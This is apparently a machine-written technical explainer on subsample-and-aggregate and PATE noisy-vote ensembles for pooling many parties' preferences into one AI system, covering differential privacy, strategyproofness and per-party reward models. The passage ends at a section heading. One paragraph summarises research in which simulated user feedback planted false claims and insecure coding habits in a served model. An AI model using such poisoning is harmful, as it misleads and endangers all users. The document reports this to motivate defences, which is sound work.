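# Subsample-and-aggregate and noisy-vote ensembles for pooling many parties' preferences in one AI system

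## Pooling many parties' preferences in one AI system

Subsample-and-aggregate and noisy-vote ensembles are ways of building one AI system from the data of many people or organisations. The developer trains a separate model on each contributor's data, lets the models vote on every question, and often adds random noise to the count before choosing the winner. Computer scientists devised both methods to protect privacy, subsample-and-aggregate in 2007 and PATE, the best-known noisy-vote method, in 2017. Because the design also limits how far any one contributor can move the result, it might also be used to steer a shared AI system by the preferences of parties who disagree and may have reason to exaggerate. A party here is any person, group or organisation whose preferences the system should reflect. Few researchers have tried the design on preferences directly, so the case for it relies on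 arithmetic and on experiments with images, text and records.

### From judgments to behaviour

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then adjust it with human judgments of its answers. Typically a person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. A party's preference data is the collection of its judgments. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) justify working from comparisons by noting that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can write rules for it.

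The comparisons cover only a sliver of all possible prompts and answers. To fill the gaps, developers train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer by how well it fits the preference data. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′:

Pr(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

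Here r(y) is the score of answer y. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising a sum with one term for each comparison.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. In the idealised case Halpern and colleagues analyse, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r(y)), where r(y) is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the developer favours high scores. Small changes in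 the scores can then cause large changes in behaviour. With β at 10, widening the gap between two answers' scores by 0.3 multiplies the odds between them by about 20.

### What pooling leaves open

When several parties share a system, the simplest approach is to pool all their comparisons and train one reward model on them. The Bradley–Terry objective does not record who made each comparison, and it treats conflicting judgments as noisy readings of a single shared opinion. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and freely adjustable scores, this method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that favors options voters tend to prefer to a randomly drawn rival. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe this as a hidden ballot inside the training objective.

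This ballot does not give each party one vote. A party that supplies ten thousand comparisons adds ten times as many terms to the sum as a party that supplies one thousand. A party may also be able to choose which comparisons it supplies, and An and Du point out that contributors who understand the rule can use both that choice and their labels to shape the outcome.

It is also hard to work out how much one party's data mattered once training is over. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues faced this problem in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), when they tried to hide individual records in trained networks. They considered treating training as a black box and adding noise to the finished parameters. They decided against it because there is generally no useful, tight account of how those parameters depend on the data, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Even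 in a single training step, one example's influence has no built-in limit, because the gradient (the adjustment computed from that example) has no maximum size known in advance. They therefore capped each example's gradient separately and added noise at each step. Ordinary pooled training puts no such cap on individual examples or parties.

Developers have tended to rely on dilution instead, expecting one person's odd judgments to have little effect among many contributors. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) give reason to doubt this in *LLM Hypnosis*. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and vote answers up or down, and found that this feedback could plant false claims and insecure coding habits in a model served to all users. However, the models were small, and in the main experiments the attacker's examples made up a tenth of the training set, far more than one ordinary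 user of a popular service would contribute. The result undercuts the assumption that user feedback is inherently harmless, but it doesn't show that any single user can do this to any system. A developer who wants to limit one party's effect has to build that limit into the system.

### A case in which misreporting pays

A party with ordinary interests, not just a saboteur, can gain by misreporting its preferences to steer the system. Averaging creates an incentive to do this. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) imagine an evaluator who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two colleagues to give it 6 each. Reporting 3 would make the average 5, but reporting 0 would lower it to 4, which is closer to the 3 the evaluator thinks the answer deserves.

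*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to how developers train language models. The parties are two labelers who judge answers that differ in two features, say brevity (feature 1) and politeness (feature 2). Labeler 1 values only feature 1, so its true weights are (1, 0). Labeler 2 values only feature 2, so its true weights are (0, 1). The system must choose between action a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and action b, with features (3/4, 0). A labeler's utility from an action is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. The system estimates both sets of weights from the preference data and selects the action with the higher total utility across the two labelers. To isolate the incentive problem, the example assumes enough data for perfect estimates.

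| Reports | Total for a | Total for b | Selected | Labeler 1's true utility | Labeler 2's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Labeler 1 reports (1, −1) | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | b | 3/4 | 0 |

Labeler 1 is indifferent to feature 2 but can raise its own utility from 1/2 to 3/4 by claiming to dislike it. Labeler 2's utility then falls to 0, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. A smaller lie would also work, because any reported weight on feature 2 below −1/2 changes the choice to b.

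The lie would also be hard to spot. Labelers choose between answers, with some randomness, rather than submitting weights. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labeler 1 picks b over a about 56% of the time when honest and about 68% when lying. On that pair, it lies by picking the answer it really does prefer, but more often than it would if it were honest.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the false report that works against adding up utilities also works against a method that protects whichever labeler is worse off. Suppose labeler 2 now values both features equally, with weights (1/2, 1/2). Honest reports again lead to a, which gives each labeler 1/2, whereas b would give labeler 2 only 3/8. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), it appears to get nothing from a, so the method switches to b and labeler 1 gets 3/4 as before. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure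 of Alignment* (2026) treats strategic behaviour of this kind as a separate line of work on alignment.

### Influence, honesty and privacy in formulas

To state these worries precisely, let D be all parties' combined data, and let D′ be the same data after one party replaces its own. Let M be the system, including any randomness in it, and let S be any set of outputs it might produce.

Influence is the most that one party can change the probabilities of the system's outputs by changing its own data:

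influence = max |Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]|

The maximum is over every possible D, D′ and S. An influence of 0 means the party makes no difference, and an influence of 1 means it decides the outcome alone in at least one situation. Labeler 1 moved action b from certain rejection to certain selection, so that labeler's influence was 1.

Differential privacy limits the same kind of change, with two numbers, ε and δ. Abadi and colleagues use the standard form, which must hold for every such D, D′ and S:

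Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one unit of data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome that had a 40% chance can rise to at most about 44%. With ε = 0, the condition is equivalent to influence being at most δ. The definition was designed for secrecy. If the output looks much the same whatever one contributor supplied, an observer can infer little about that contributor.

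Abadi and colleagues treated one labelled image as the unit of privacy. For shared preferences, the unit should be the whole party, because a party may contribute thousands of comparisons, and a guarantee for any one of them gives little protection to all of them together. *User-level* privacy covers everything that one user contributes, and *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) recommends it where one user may supply many training examples.

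The other two definitions concern incentives. Write D_i for party i's honest data, D̃_i for any data it might submit instead, D_−i for everyone else's data, and u_i for party i's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule is strategyproof if no party can ever do better on average by misreporting, whatever the others submit:

E[u_i(M(D_i, D_−i))] ≥ E[u_i(M(D̃_i, D_−i))]

It is approximately strategyproof if misreporting can gain a party at most a stated small amount γ:

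E[u_i(M(D_i, D_−i))] ≥ E[u_i(M(D̃_i, D_−i))] − γ

The rule in the two-labeler example fails the first test. It would pass the second only if γ were at least 1/4, which is not a small value.

Differential privacy limits how much any one party can affect the outcome, and McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that this also limits the incentive to lie. But as Pai and Roth acknowledge in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), if no report changes the outcome much, then any report, honest or not, is nearly the best a party can make. Differential privacy therefore removes most of the incentive to lie without adding an incentive to take care to report accurately.

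### Separate models and a blurred count

This design limits each party's influence by keeping the parties' data separate. The developer trains a separate model, the party model, on each party's preference data alone. For each question, every party model picks an answer, and an aggregator, the rule that turns many outputs into one, counts the picks. A party that supplies a huge number of comparisons, or wildly exaggerated ones, still gets only one vote. The developer doesn't need to understand how training responds to data, the obstacle Abadi and colleagues faced, because each party model adds one vote to one answer's count, however strangely the model turns out.

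With counting alone, a single vote can still decide a close contest, so influence, which is a worst-case measure, stays at 1. To reduce this influence, the aggregator adds a random number to each answer's count and announces the answer with the highest total, a procedure known as a noisy vote. If the random numbers are typically dozens of votes in size, one vote more or less changes each answer's chance of winning only slightly.

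Suppose 250 organisations share an assistant, and each has one party model. The party models vote on two questions, each with two possible answers, and split 230 to 20 on question P and 130 to 120 on question Q. The margin, or the winner's count minus the runner-up's, is 210 votes on P and 10 on Q. An organisation that retrains its model on false data can switch at most one vote on each question. If its model had voted for the leading answer both times, switching those votes would change the counts to 229 to 21 on P and 129 to 121 on Q, reducing each margin by two.

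When the aggregator uses noise, it draws a new random number for each count from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 40 votes. About two thirds of these numbers fall within 40 votes of zero. Noise this large will almost never overturn a lead of 210 votes but will often overturn a lead of 10.

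## How subsample-and-aggregate and PATE work

Subsample-and-aggregate began as a way to publish results computed from confidential records without exposing any one person's record. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011, the full version of a paper first presented in 2007) describes a hypothetical trusted agency that holds a database. The agency runs programs that outsiders send it and returns the results with enough random noise added to hide any one person's contribution.

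How large that is depends on the program's *global sensitivity*, the most its result can change when one person's data changes, over every database the agency might hold. For a result f(D) on data D, the agency releases

f(D) + Laplace noise with scale (global sensitivity of f) / ε

and this satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. Laplace noise is symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero, and it lands more than t scales away from zero with probability e^(−t).

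The global sensitivity of a headcount is 1. For a training procedure, usually nobody can work out a useful figure, a problem Abadi and colleagues faced. If the agency knows only that a result lies between 0 and 1, it has to assume that one person could change it by 1. At ε = 0.1, the noise would then have a scale of 10, ten times the largest possible result.

### Splitting the data to shrink the noise

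Subsample-and-aggregate gets round this by running the program many times on small pieces of the data. The agency splits the data into M blocks that do not overlap (M now stands for a number of blocks, not for the system), runs the same program on each block, averages the M results and adds noise to the average. Call the results z_1, …, z_M, each between 0 and 1. If someone changes the data in block j, only z_j can change, so

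|average before − average after| = |z_j − z_j′| / M ≤ 1/M

This holds no matter how erratic the program is. The noise can therefore have a scale of 1/(Mε), which *Differentially Private Methods for Releasing Results of Stability Analyses* (Yang and Reiter, 2023) gives for results in this range. With M = 250 and ε = 0.1, the scale is 1/(250 × 0.1) = 0.04.

Suppose the 250 organisations in the earlier example each have a model that rates an answer from 0 to 1, and the ratings average 0.62. With noise of scale 0.04 added, the published figure will fall within 0.12 of that average, between 0.50 and 0.74, 95% of the time. If one organisation rigs its model to return 0 instead of 1, the average falls by 0.004, a tenth of the noise scale.

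One drawback, as Yang and Reiter point out, is that the agency publishes the average of many small analyses, which need not equal the result of one analysis on all the data. Each block must also be as large as a dataset that would have sufficed without privacy, which is why Brown, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time*, call the method "quite data-hungry". Many standard uses need about (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) blocks, up to a constant factor, which is about 115 blocks at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

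Brown and colleagues' method can reduce the amount of data needed for statistics that never fall when new data are added, but it runs the program on a large number of overlapping random samples, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the reduction in data. The reduction isn't worth the extra computation when each run trains a model, and the overlapping samples would mix every party's data into many of the models.

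In the original method, Nissim and colleagues simplified their proofs by drawing M random samples independently instead of cutting the data into separate blocks. One record could then land in several samples, and the proof allows for it to affect up to √M of the results, or about 16 when M is 250. If the blocks are separate and each party's data stays within one block, a party can affect only one result.

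### Why a median needs smooth sensitivity

Averaging works only if the results have a known range, so agencies usually clip them to fixed limits first or use a winsorized mean, which pulls extreme values in to a chosen percentile. Ramsay and Spicker (2025), in *Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean*, note that under differential privacy with δ = 0 both methods need tight limits on the inputs. This is difficult for reward models because their scores have no natural maximum or minimum.

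Even within fixed limits, a minority of extreme results can shift an average substantially. If 200 models rate an answer 0.8 and 50 rate it 0, the average is 0.64. The median, the middle value when the results are sorted, is still 0.8.

The median's global sensitivity is as large as it could be. With 251 models, the median is the single middle value. If 126 models return 0 and 125 return 1, the median is 0, but switching one model from 0 to 1 changes it to 1. Noise scaled to this worst case would again have a scale of 10 at ε = 0.1.

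Real results are rarely so finely balanced. If they cluster around the middle, changing one of them moves the median only to a nearby value. The *local sensitivity* is the most that changing one result can move the median, starting from the actual results. Bun and Steinke (2019) explain in *Average-Case Averages* that scaling the noise to this smaller number can leak information, because local sensitivity, and therefore the amount of noise, can differ sharply between two nearly identical datasets.

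An example from Nissim and colleagues, adapted to 251 models, shows the leak. If 127 models return 0 and 124 return 1, no single change can move the median, so the local sensitivity is 0 and the agency publishes exactly 0, with no noise. If one model then switches to 1, the median is still 0, but one more switch would move it to 1, so the local sensitivity is 1 and the agency adds a lot of noise. Anyone who sees a published figure other than 0 can rule out the first dataset with certainty.

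*Smooth sensitivity* is the remedy. Write LS(D′) for the local sensitivity at a dataset D′, and d(D, D′) for the number of entries (here, model results) in which D and D′ differ. Then

S(D) = max over all D′ of [ LS(D′) · e^(−b·d(D, D′)) ]

where b is a small positive number. The formula searches every possible dataset for places where the median could jump, and discounts each jump by its distance from the real data. A jump two changes away counts almost in full, and one a hundred changes away may count for little. Altering one result changes each distance by at most one, so S itself changes by a factor of at most e^b, and the noise level gives away very little. Nissim and colleagues prove that S is the smallest function that has this property and never falls below the local sensitivity.

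How much this helps depends heavily on ε. In one of their recipes, the noise is Laplace with scale 2S/ε, and b is ε/(2·ln(2/δ)). For 251 results spaced evenly between 0 and 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵, the recipe gives a scale of about 0.07 at ε = 1, where the worst-case method would need 1. At ε = 0.1, it gives about 7 instead of 10, which is still too much noise to be useful. The plain average needs a scale of only 0.04 at that ε. A developer who wants the median's resistance to extreme results at a strict privacy level needs many more blocks than 250. Bun and Steinke offer a compromise, the trimmed mean, which drops a set number of the highest and lowest results and averages the rest.

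### From averages to votes

Often the parties have to choose an answer, and their choices can be counted even when there is no sensible way to average them. Yang and Reiter, for instance, ask a yes-or-no question of each block and add noise to the number of yeses. One block can change that number by at most one, so there is no need to clip values or search for possible jumps.

PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, extends counting to questions with several possible answers and then trains a new model on the winners. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced it, in a paper that later work dates to 2017. It runs as follows:

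1. The developer divides the training data into disjoint sets, so that no two models share an example.
2. The developer trains one party model (a "teacher", in the PATE papers) on each set, by any method that suits the data.
3. For an input x, each party model picks one of the possible answers. The aggregator counts n_j(x), the number of models that picked answer j.
4. The aggregator adds a fresh random number to each count.
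5. It releases the answer with the highest noisy count and keeps the counts themselves secret.
6. The developer repeats steps 3 to 5 on a fixed number of public inputs, trains a student on those inputs and the released answers, and deploys the student.

For preference data, the natural input is a prompt with two candidate answers, and each party's model votes for the answer its party would prefer. The released label has the same form as a human comparison, so a developer could use it to train a reward model or to adjust a language model directly. Papernot and colleagues used simpler inputs, mostly images of digits, and created their "parties" by splitting one dataset. They say the method also applies when the data are already divided for reasons of privacy, regulation or competition, and when each model is trained separately by its own method. This would cover organisations that keep their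 preference data to themselves.

The PATE papers define privacy for a single training example rather than a whole party. But the first paper's analysis holds even if changing one example changes the model trained on it in any way. Replacing a party's entire dataset can't change that model more, so the same guarantee covers the whole party, as long as all its data went into one model.

Most research on private learning from preferences takes a different approach from PATE. According to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), methods that protect a whole comparison typically add noise to the gradients during training, and much recent work protects only the choice between two answers, treating the prompt and the answers as public. PATE leaves training unchanged and adds noise only to the vote, so it protects the prompts and answers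 in a party's private data as well as the party's choices.

### The Laplace rule and the Gaussian rule

The 2017 version of PATE blurs the counts with Laplace noise:

released answer = the j with the highest n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ)

Lap(1/γ) is a fresh draw of Laplace noise with scale 1/γ, measured in votes. This γ is unrelated to the γ in the definition of approximately strategyproof. When a party model changes its vote, one answer loses a vote and another gains one, so each released answer satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2γ and δ = 0. In their main experiments, Papernot and colleagues used 250 models and γ = 0.05, so the noise had a scale of 20 votes and each answer had ε = 0.1 by this formula.

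A smaller γ means more noise and stronger privacy. The passage that introduces the rule in the 2017 paper has this backwards, with a large γ giving a strong guarantee, but the paper's privacy analysis has it right.

In 2018, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, replaced the Laplace noise with noise from a normal, or Gaussian, distribution:

released answer = the j with the highest n_j(x) + N(0, σ²)

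N(0, σ²) is a normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ, again measured in votes. The 250-organisation example used this kind of noise with σ = 40, so we can now calculate how often the noise changes the outcome on questions P and Q.

Each count gets its own draw, so what matters is the difference between the two draws. That difference is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2 × 40, or about 57 votes. The losing answer comes out ahead only if the difference favours it by more than the margin, which happens with probability

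Pr(losing answer released) = ½ · erfc(margin / 2σ)

where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard function for the tails of a bell curve. The 2018 paper has a version for more than two answers, which adds one such term for each losing answer and gives an upper limit on the chance that the leader loses.

| Question | Votes | Margin | Chance of releasing the losing answer | Same, after one supporter of the leader switches |
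|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 230 to 20 | 210 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 8,500 |
| Q | 130 to 120 | 10 | 43.0% | 44.4% |

On P, the switch makes almost no difference. On Q, it gains the organisation 1.4 percentage points, but the system releases the less popular answer 43% of the time whatever that organisation does. The noise keeps one vote from settling a close question, but it also makes the result nearly random.

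More parties would make the losing answer less likely to win. If 2,500 organisations split in the same proportions on Q, 1,300 to 1,200, the margin would be 100 votes and the losing answer would win only about 4% of the time. In the image experiments, the researchers could create more models by dividing the data into smaller parts, until each model had too little data to be accurate. When each model stands for a real party, there can be only as many models as parties. The images were also easy to agree on. With 250 models, the average margin on the digit datasets was more than 150 votes, or 60% of the total, which is closer to P than to Q.

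Gaussian noise suits this job because very large draws are rarer than with Laplace noise. If the aggregator used Laplace noise with the same standard deviation of 40 votes, the losing answer on P would win about 1 time in 700 instead of 1 in 10,000. On Q the two kinds of noise would hardly differ. The 2018 paper overstates the advantage. For a lead of 4σ, it puts the chance that the losing answer wins under Gaussian noise at about one in ten million, but its own erfc formula gives about 1 in 430.

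Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, tested a family of noise distributions that includes the Laplace and the Gaussian. They found that none beat the Gaussian in PATE voting, though the differences were small. Other researchers have changed the voting rule, and *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) lists one variant that uses smooth sensitivity in the vote.

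### Aggregators that can decline to answer

Close votes are a bad deal for a developer who cares about privacy. They reveal more about individual models than lopsided votes do, and on a task with right answers they are also more likely to produce a wrong label. The 2018 paper therefore introduces the *Confident aggregator*, which answers only when enough models seem to agree. It needs three settings: a consensus threshold T, a noise level σ1 for checking the threshold, and a noise level σ2 for choosing the answer. For each input x:

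1. Find the highest vote count, add a draw from N(0, σ1²), and compare the total with T.
2. If the total is at least T, add a fresh draw from N(0, σ2²) to every count and release the answer with the highest noisy count.
3. If the total is below T, release no answer. The student's training then skips this input.

The check needs its own noise because a refusal also reveals information. If the aggregator compared the exact count with T, a single party's model could determine whether an answer appeared at all. Papernot and colleagues usually make σ1 much larger than σ2, because every input adds privacy loss from the check, while only inputs that pass add privacy loss from an answer. For handwritten digits, with 250 models, they chose T = 200, σ1 = 150 and σ2 = 40.

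A σ1 that large makes the threshold imprecise. Under the digit settings, question P would pass the check about 58% of the time and question Q about 32%. The paper recommends setting T at 60% to 80% of the number of models, but the settings chosen in its own search were often outside that range. For census records and photographs of house numbers, T was 300, although only 250 models were voting. Even a unanimous answer could then pass only if the noise added at least 50 votes, which happens about 40% of the time at the σ1 of 200 used there. This does little harm when the developer has many spare inputs and can use any of them for training. A developer who needs the parties' answer to a particular question may not get it, even when they all agree.

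The *Interactive aggregator* also uses what the student has already learned. For each answer j, the student gives a probability p_j(x), and with M models voting, the aggregator computes n_j(x) − M·p_j(x), the number of votes for j beyond what the student predicts. If the largest of these differences, plus noise, reaches T, the aggregator releases a noisy winner as before. If it falls short of T but the student is confident enough, the student's own answer becomes the training label. Otherwise, the input gets no label. Using the student's predictions adds no privacy loss, because the student has seen only public inputs and released answers.

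A new student has no useful predictions to compare, so training starts with the Confident aggregator and switches to the Interactive one later. In a task of recognising 150 printed symbols, Papernot and colleagues used 5,000 models and the Confident aggregator to label roughly 3,400 of 6,000 inputs, then submitted 10,000 more to the Interactive aggregator.

### Why there is a student at all

The party models vote only a fixed number of times, during the student's training. Each answer released from a vote discloses a little more about the party models, but once training ends, users can ask the student any number of questions without adding to the total disclosed. If the party models instead voted on every user request, that total would grow for as long as people used the system. To limit it, the developer would have to keep adding noise until the answers became worthless.

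The party models also cannot be made public. Nothing in their training stops them from memorising their data, so anyone who obtained a model's parameters might be able to extract some of it. The student's parameters can be public because differential privacy is preserved under *post-processing*, which means that anything computed from protected outputs, without going back to the private data, is at least as well protected as those outputs. This covers both training the student on released labels and anything an attacker might do with the finished student.

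A party's data can influence the student only by changing the released labels, so the party cannot change the probabilities of the student's behaviour by more than it can change the probabilities of the whole set of labels. The developer can rely on this limit without knowing how the student learns.

PATE works best when the student can learn from few labels. In the first PATE paper, one student had 9,000 images of handwritten digits but used released labels for only 100 of them. It learned from the rest with a semi-supervised method, which picks up the general structure of the data from unlabelled examples. A language model already trained on a large body of text might also need few labels, but the image experiments cannot show how many it would need to learn the preferences of 250 organisations.

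The inputs must come from outside the parties' private data. For images, this meant setting aside some pictures as public. For preferences, someone has to supply the prompts and candidate answers that the party models vote on. If a party could write some of those prompts, or choose which ones were voted on, it could shape the student in a way that the noise in the count does not limit.

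## Dividing the data and training a model for each party

A developer could shuffle every party's comparisons together and assign them to the models at random, or keep each party's comparisons together in one model's training data. Random assignment suits images that don't belong to any particular party. With preference data, it undoes the limit on each party's influence, because one party's comparisons end up in many models' training data and can change many votes.

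If a party supplies n comparisons and the developer deals them at random among M models, the average number of models they reach is

M · (1 − (1 − 1/M)^n)

With 250 models, 19 comparisons reach about 18 models, and 1,000 comparisons reach about 245. Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues (2022) show in *Individualized PATE* that the privacy loss from each released answer grows with the square of the number of votes that one contributor's data can change. At the same noise level, the loss is more than 300 times as large when a contributor's data can change 18 votes as when it can change only one.

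Splitting by party avoids this. If all of a party's data are used to train one model, the guarantee that Papernot and colleagues proved covers everything the party submits, including its labels, prompts and number of comparisons. The developer has to decide what counts as one party before collecting any data, for instance whether a company and its subsidiaries get one model or several.

### How few judgments each person gives

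Splitting the data by party leaves little to train each model on. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people on value-laden and controversial topics. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, rated up to four answers on a sliding scale, and continued the conversation with the model that gave the best one (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, *PRISM-X*, 2026). The median participant made only 19 comparisons, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment. Its 3,603 annotators chose the best of four answers a median of 67 times each.

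Logs from public chatbots contain less data per person. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models. There were 13,383 users, with about two and a half conversations each. After keeping only users with at least five comparisons, and only comparisons on which tastes might differ, they had 131 users with a median of seven comparisons.

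Some of these labels may not express a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before fitting models to individuals. A developer can check this by asking each party some questions twice. If a party repeats its choice 80% of the time, and its choices are equally noisy on every question, no model can correctly predict its choices more than about 89% of the time.

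### Building a party model from a few dozen comparisons

The party model that takes the least compute to build needs no training. The developer puts the party's past choices into the prompt of a public language model and asks which of two new answers the party would prefer.

Another option is a linear score on fixed features. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers φ(y), and party i's model is one weight for each number:

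r_i(y) = θ_i · φ(y)

The developer fits the weights θ_i to the party's own comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, usually adding a penalty that keeps the weights small. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses this form and studies how to estimate the weights from as few comparisons as possible.

A third option is a small adapter, a set of extra trainable weights inside a language model whose other weights stay fixed. Even so, in a model with 4,096 internal dimensions, a typical adapter (of rank 8) adds 65,536 weights for a single square matrix, 16 times as many as a linear score on 4,096 features needs.

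With only a few dozen comparisons per party, training fewer of the model's parameters works better. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports experiments that trained a separate model for each simulated user. With 5 to 40 answers from the user, freezing the language model and training only a linear layer on top worked best. Training the whole network very gently worked better with 100 or more. The paper doesn't test adapters, which fall between the two. A model trained on one user alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as a method that learned its features from many users.

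Examples in a prompt help only if the language model is strong enough to use them. Ryan and colleagues found that examples did almost nothing for a 3-billion-parameter model but raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model by a few points. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model three relevant examples per question and got results close to random guessing. Both teams used models from 2023 and 2024, so current models may benefit more from the same examples.

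The table gives accuracies on real people's choices. The rows from *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) show a comparison with one reward model trained on everybody's labels. The rows from Ryan and colleagues show a comparison with the same 70-billion-parameter model without the examples.

| Data | Comparisons per person | Not personalised | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Ryan and colleagues) | often 5–15 | 54.4% | 57.8% |
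| Chatbot Arena (Ryan and colleagues) | often 5–15 | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Chatbot Arena (Xu and colleagues) | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot Arena (Xu and colleagues) | 25 | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| Reddit summaries (Xu and colleagues) | 100 | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Reddit summaries (Xu and colleagues) | 150 | 64.4% | 70.9% |

Ryan and colleagues' method scores lower partly because they kept only comparisons on which five language-model judges disagreed. Its gain on Chatbot Arena is within the margin of error. Xu and colleagues' method learns a set of scoring directions from all users together and trains on extra unlabelled answers that it grades itself. A developer who keeps parties separate therefore cannot count on the same gains.

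*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It splits each user's score into a shared part and a personal part. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the personal part gave no reliable improvement, even for users with more than 200 comparisons. For new users with 5 to 50 comparisons, fitting a personal part never beat using the shared part alone. The paper also reports that the published code for LoRe, a well-known method for personal reward models, formatted preferred answers as plain text and rejected answers as bracketed lists, so a model could tell them apart by punctuation. With the formatting fixed, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

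Kirk and colleagues found a similar result when people judged the finished models. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to compare several models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred models trained on PRISM data to a generic one, but a model adjusted to each person's own ratings did only marginally better than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

These results don't show that people lack individual preferences, because the method could have missed weak or complicated ones. It did find a strong artificial preference that Eldagla and colleagues planted in the PRISM data. With the same number of comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

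*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports a more hopeful result from a small human study. The researchers learned a few features from simulated users, then used 15 comparisons from each of 28 volunteers to estimate how that volunteer weighted the features. The volunteers preferred answers tailored to them over GPT-4o's standard answers 67% of the time. Since the features came from simulated users, no volunteer could have affected another's model, which is the separation this design needs. But the volunteers were all graduate students and postdocs in technical fields, and the researchers didn't test whether they would have liked answers tailored to someone else just as much.

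That missing comparison matters for a vote because, if every party model starts from the same public model and hardly changes, the models will agree with one another and the aggregator will report a consensus that comes from the public model. To check for this, the developer can hold back some of each party's comparisons and predict them twice, once with the party's own model and once with another party's. If the party's own model does no better, its vote doesn't represent that party's preferences in particular. Eldagla and colleagues found a gap between the two models of 40 percentage points on their artificial users and about zero on PRISM and Community Alignment.

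Separate models do much better with plenty of data. Dong and colleagues used datasets of 53,000 to 333,000 comparisons with only five to eight users each, and found that training a separate reward model for each user was the second-best method they tried. The best, which shared information across users, improved on it by at most 6%. Separate models were also better at preserving the views of a simulated user who agreed with the majority only a third of the time.

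### What weak models do to the count

Inaccurate party models shrink the margin. If each model picks its party's preferred answer with probability p, and the errors are independent, the average margin is the true margin times (2p − 1). On question P from the earlier example, 250 organisations split 230 to 20. Models that are right 65% of the time reduce the average margin from 210 votes to 63. With noise of 40 votes on each count, the less popular answer wins about 14% of the time instead of 1 time in 10,000. On question Q, which split 130 to 120, the less popular answer wins 48% of the time. Models built on the same public model are likely to make the same mistakes, which could push the count further in one direction.

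### Putting several parties in one block

A developer can give each model more data by training it on a block of several parties. Each block has one vote, so a party still cannot change more than one vote. But with fewer votes, the same amount of noise is more likely to change the result. If the 250 organisations form 50 blocks of five, and all 50 blocks vote for the leading answer on P, the losing answer still wins about 19% of the time. Separate models for each organisation would do better than that if they were right more than about 62% of the time. The 57.8% that Ryan and colleagues reached on PRISM is below this threshold, while the 81% that Xu and colleagues reached on Chatbot Arena is well above it.

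The problems of pooling also arise within a block. If one organisation supplies 10,000 comparisons and the other four supply 1,000 each, it accounts for 71% of the training objective and can probably decide the block's vote alone. The developer can divide the weight of each comparison by the number its party supplied, so that every party counts equally in training. A party then can't win by volume, but it can still gain by exaggerating, as in the two-labeler example. A saboteur can also ruin the vote of the four honest parties that share its block. Parties should therefore not choose their own blocks, because a saboteur could then choose which parties' vote to ruin.

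Grouping organisations into blocks also hides dissent. If the 20 organisations in the minority on P are assigned to blocks at random, most will be outnumbered there, and the vote count may show almost no opposition.

### Overlapping blocks and unequal votes

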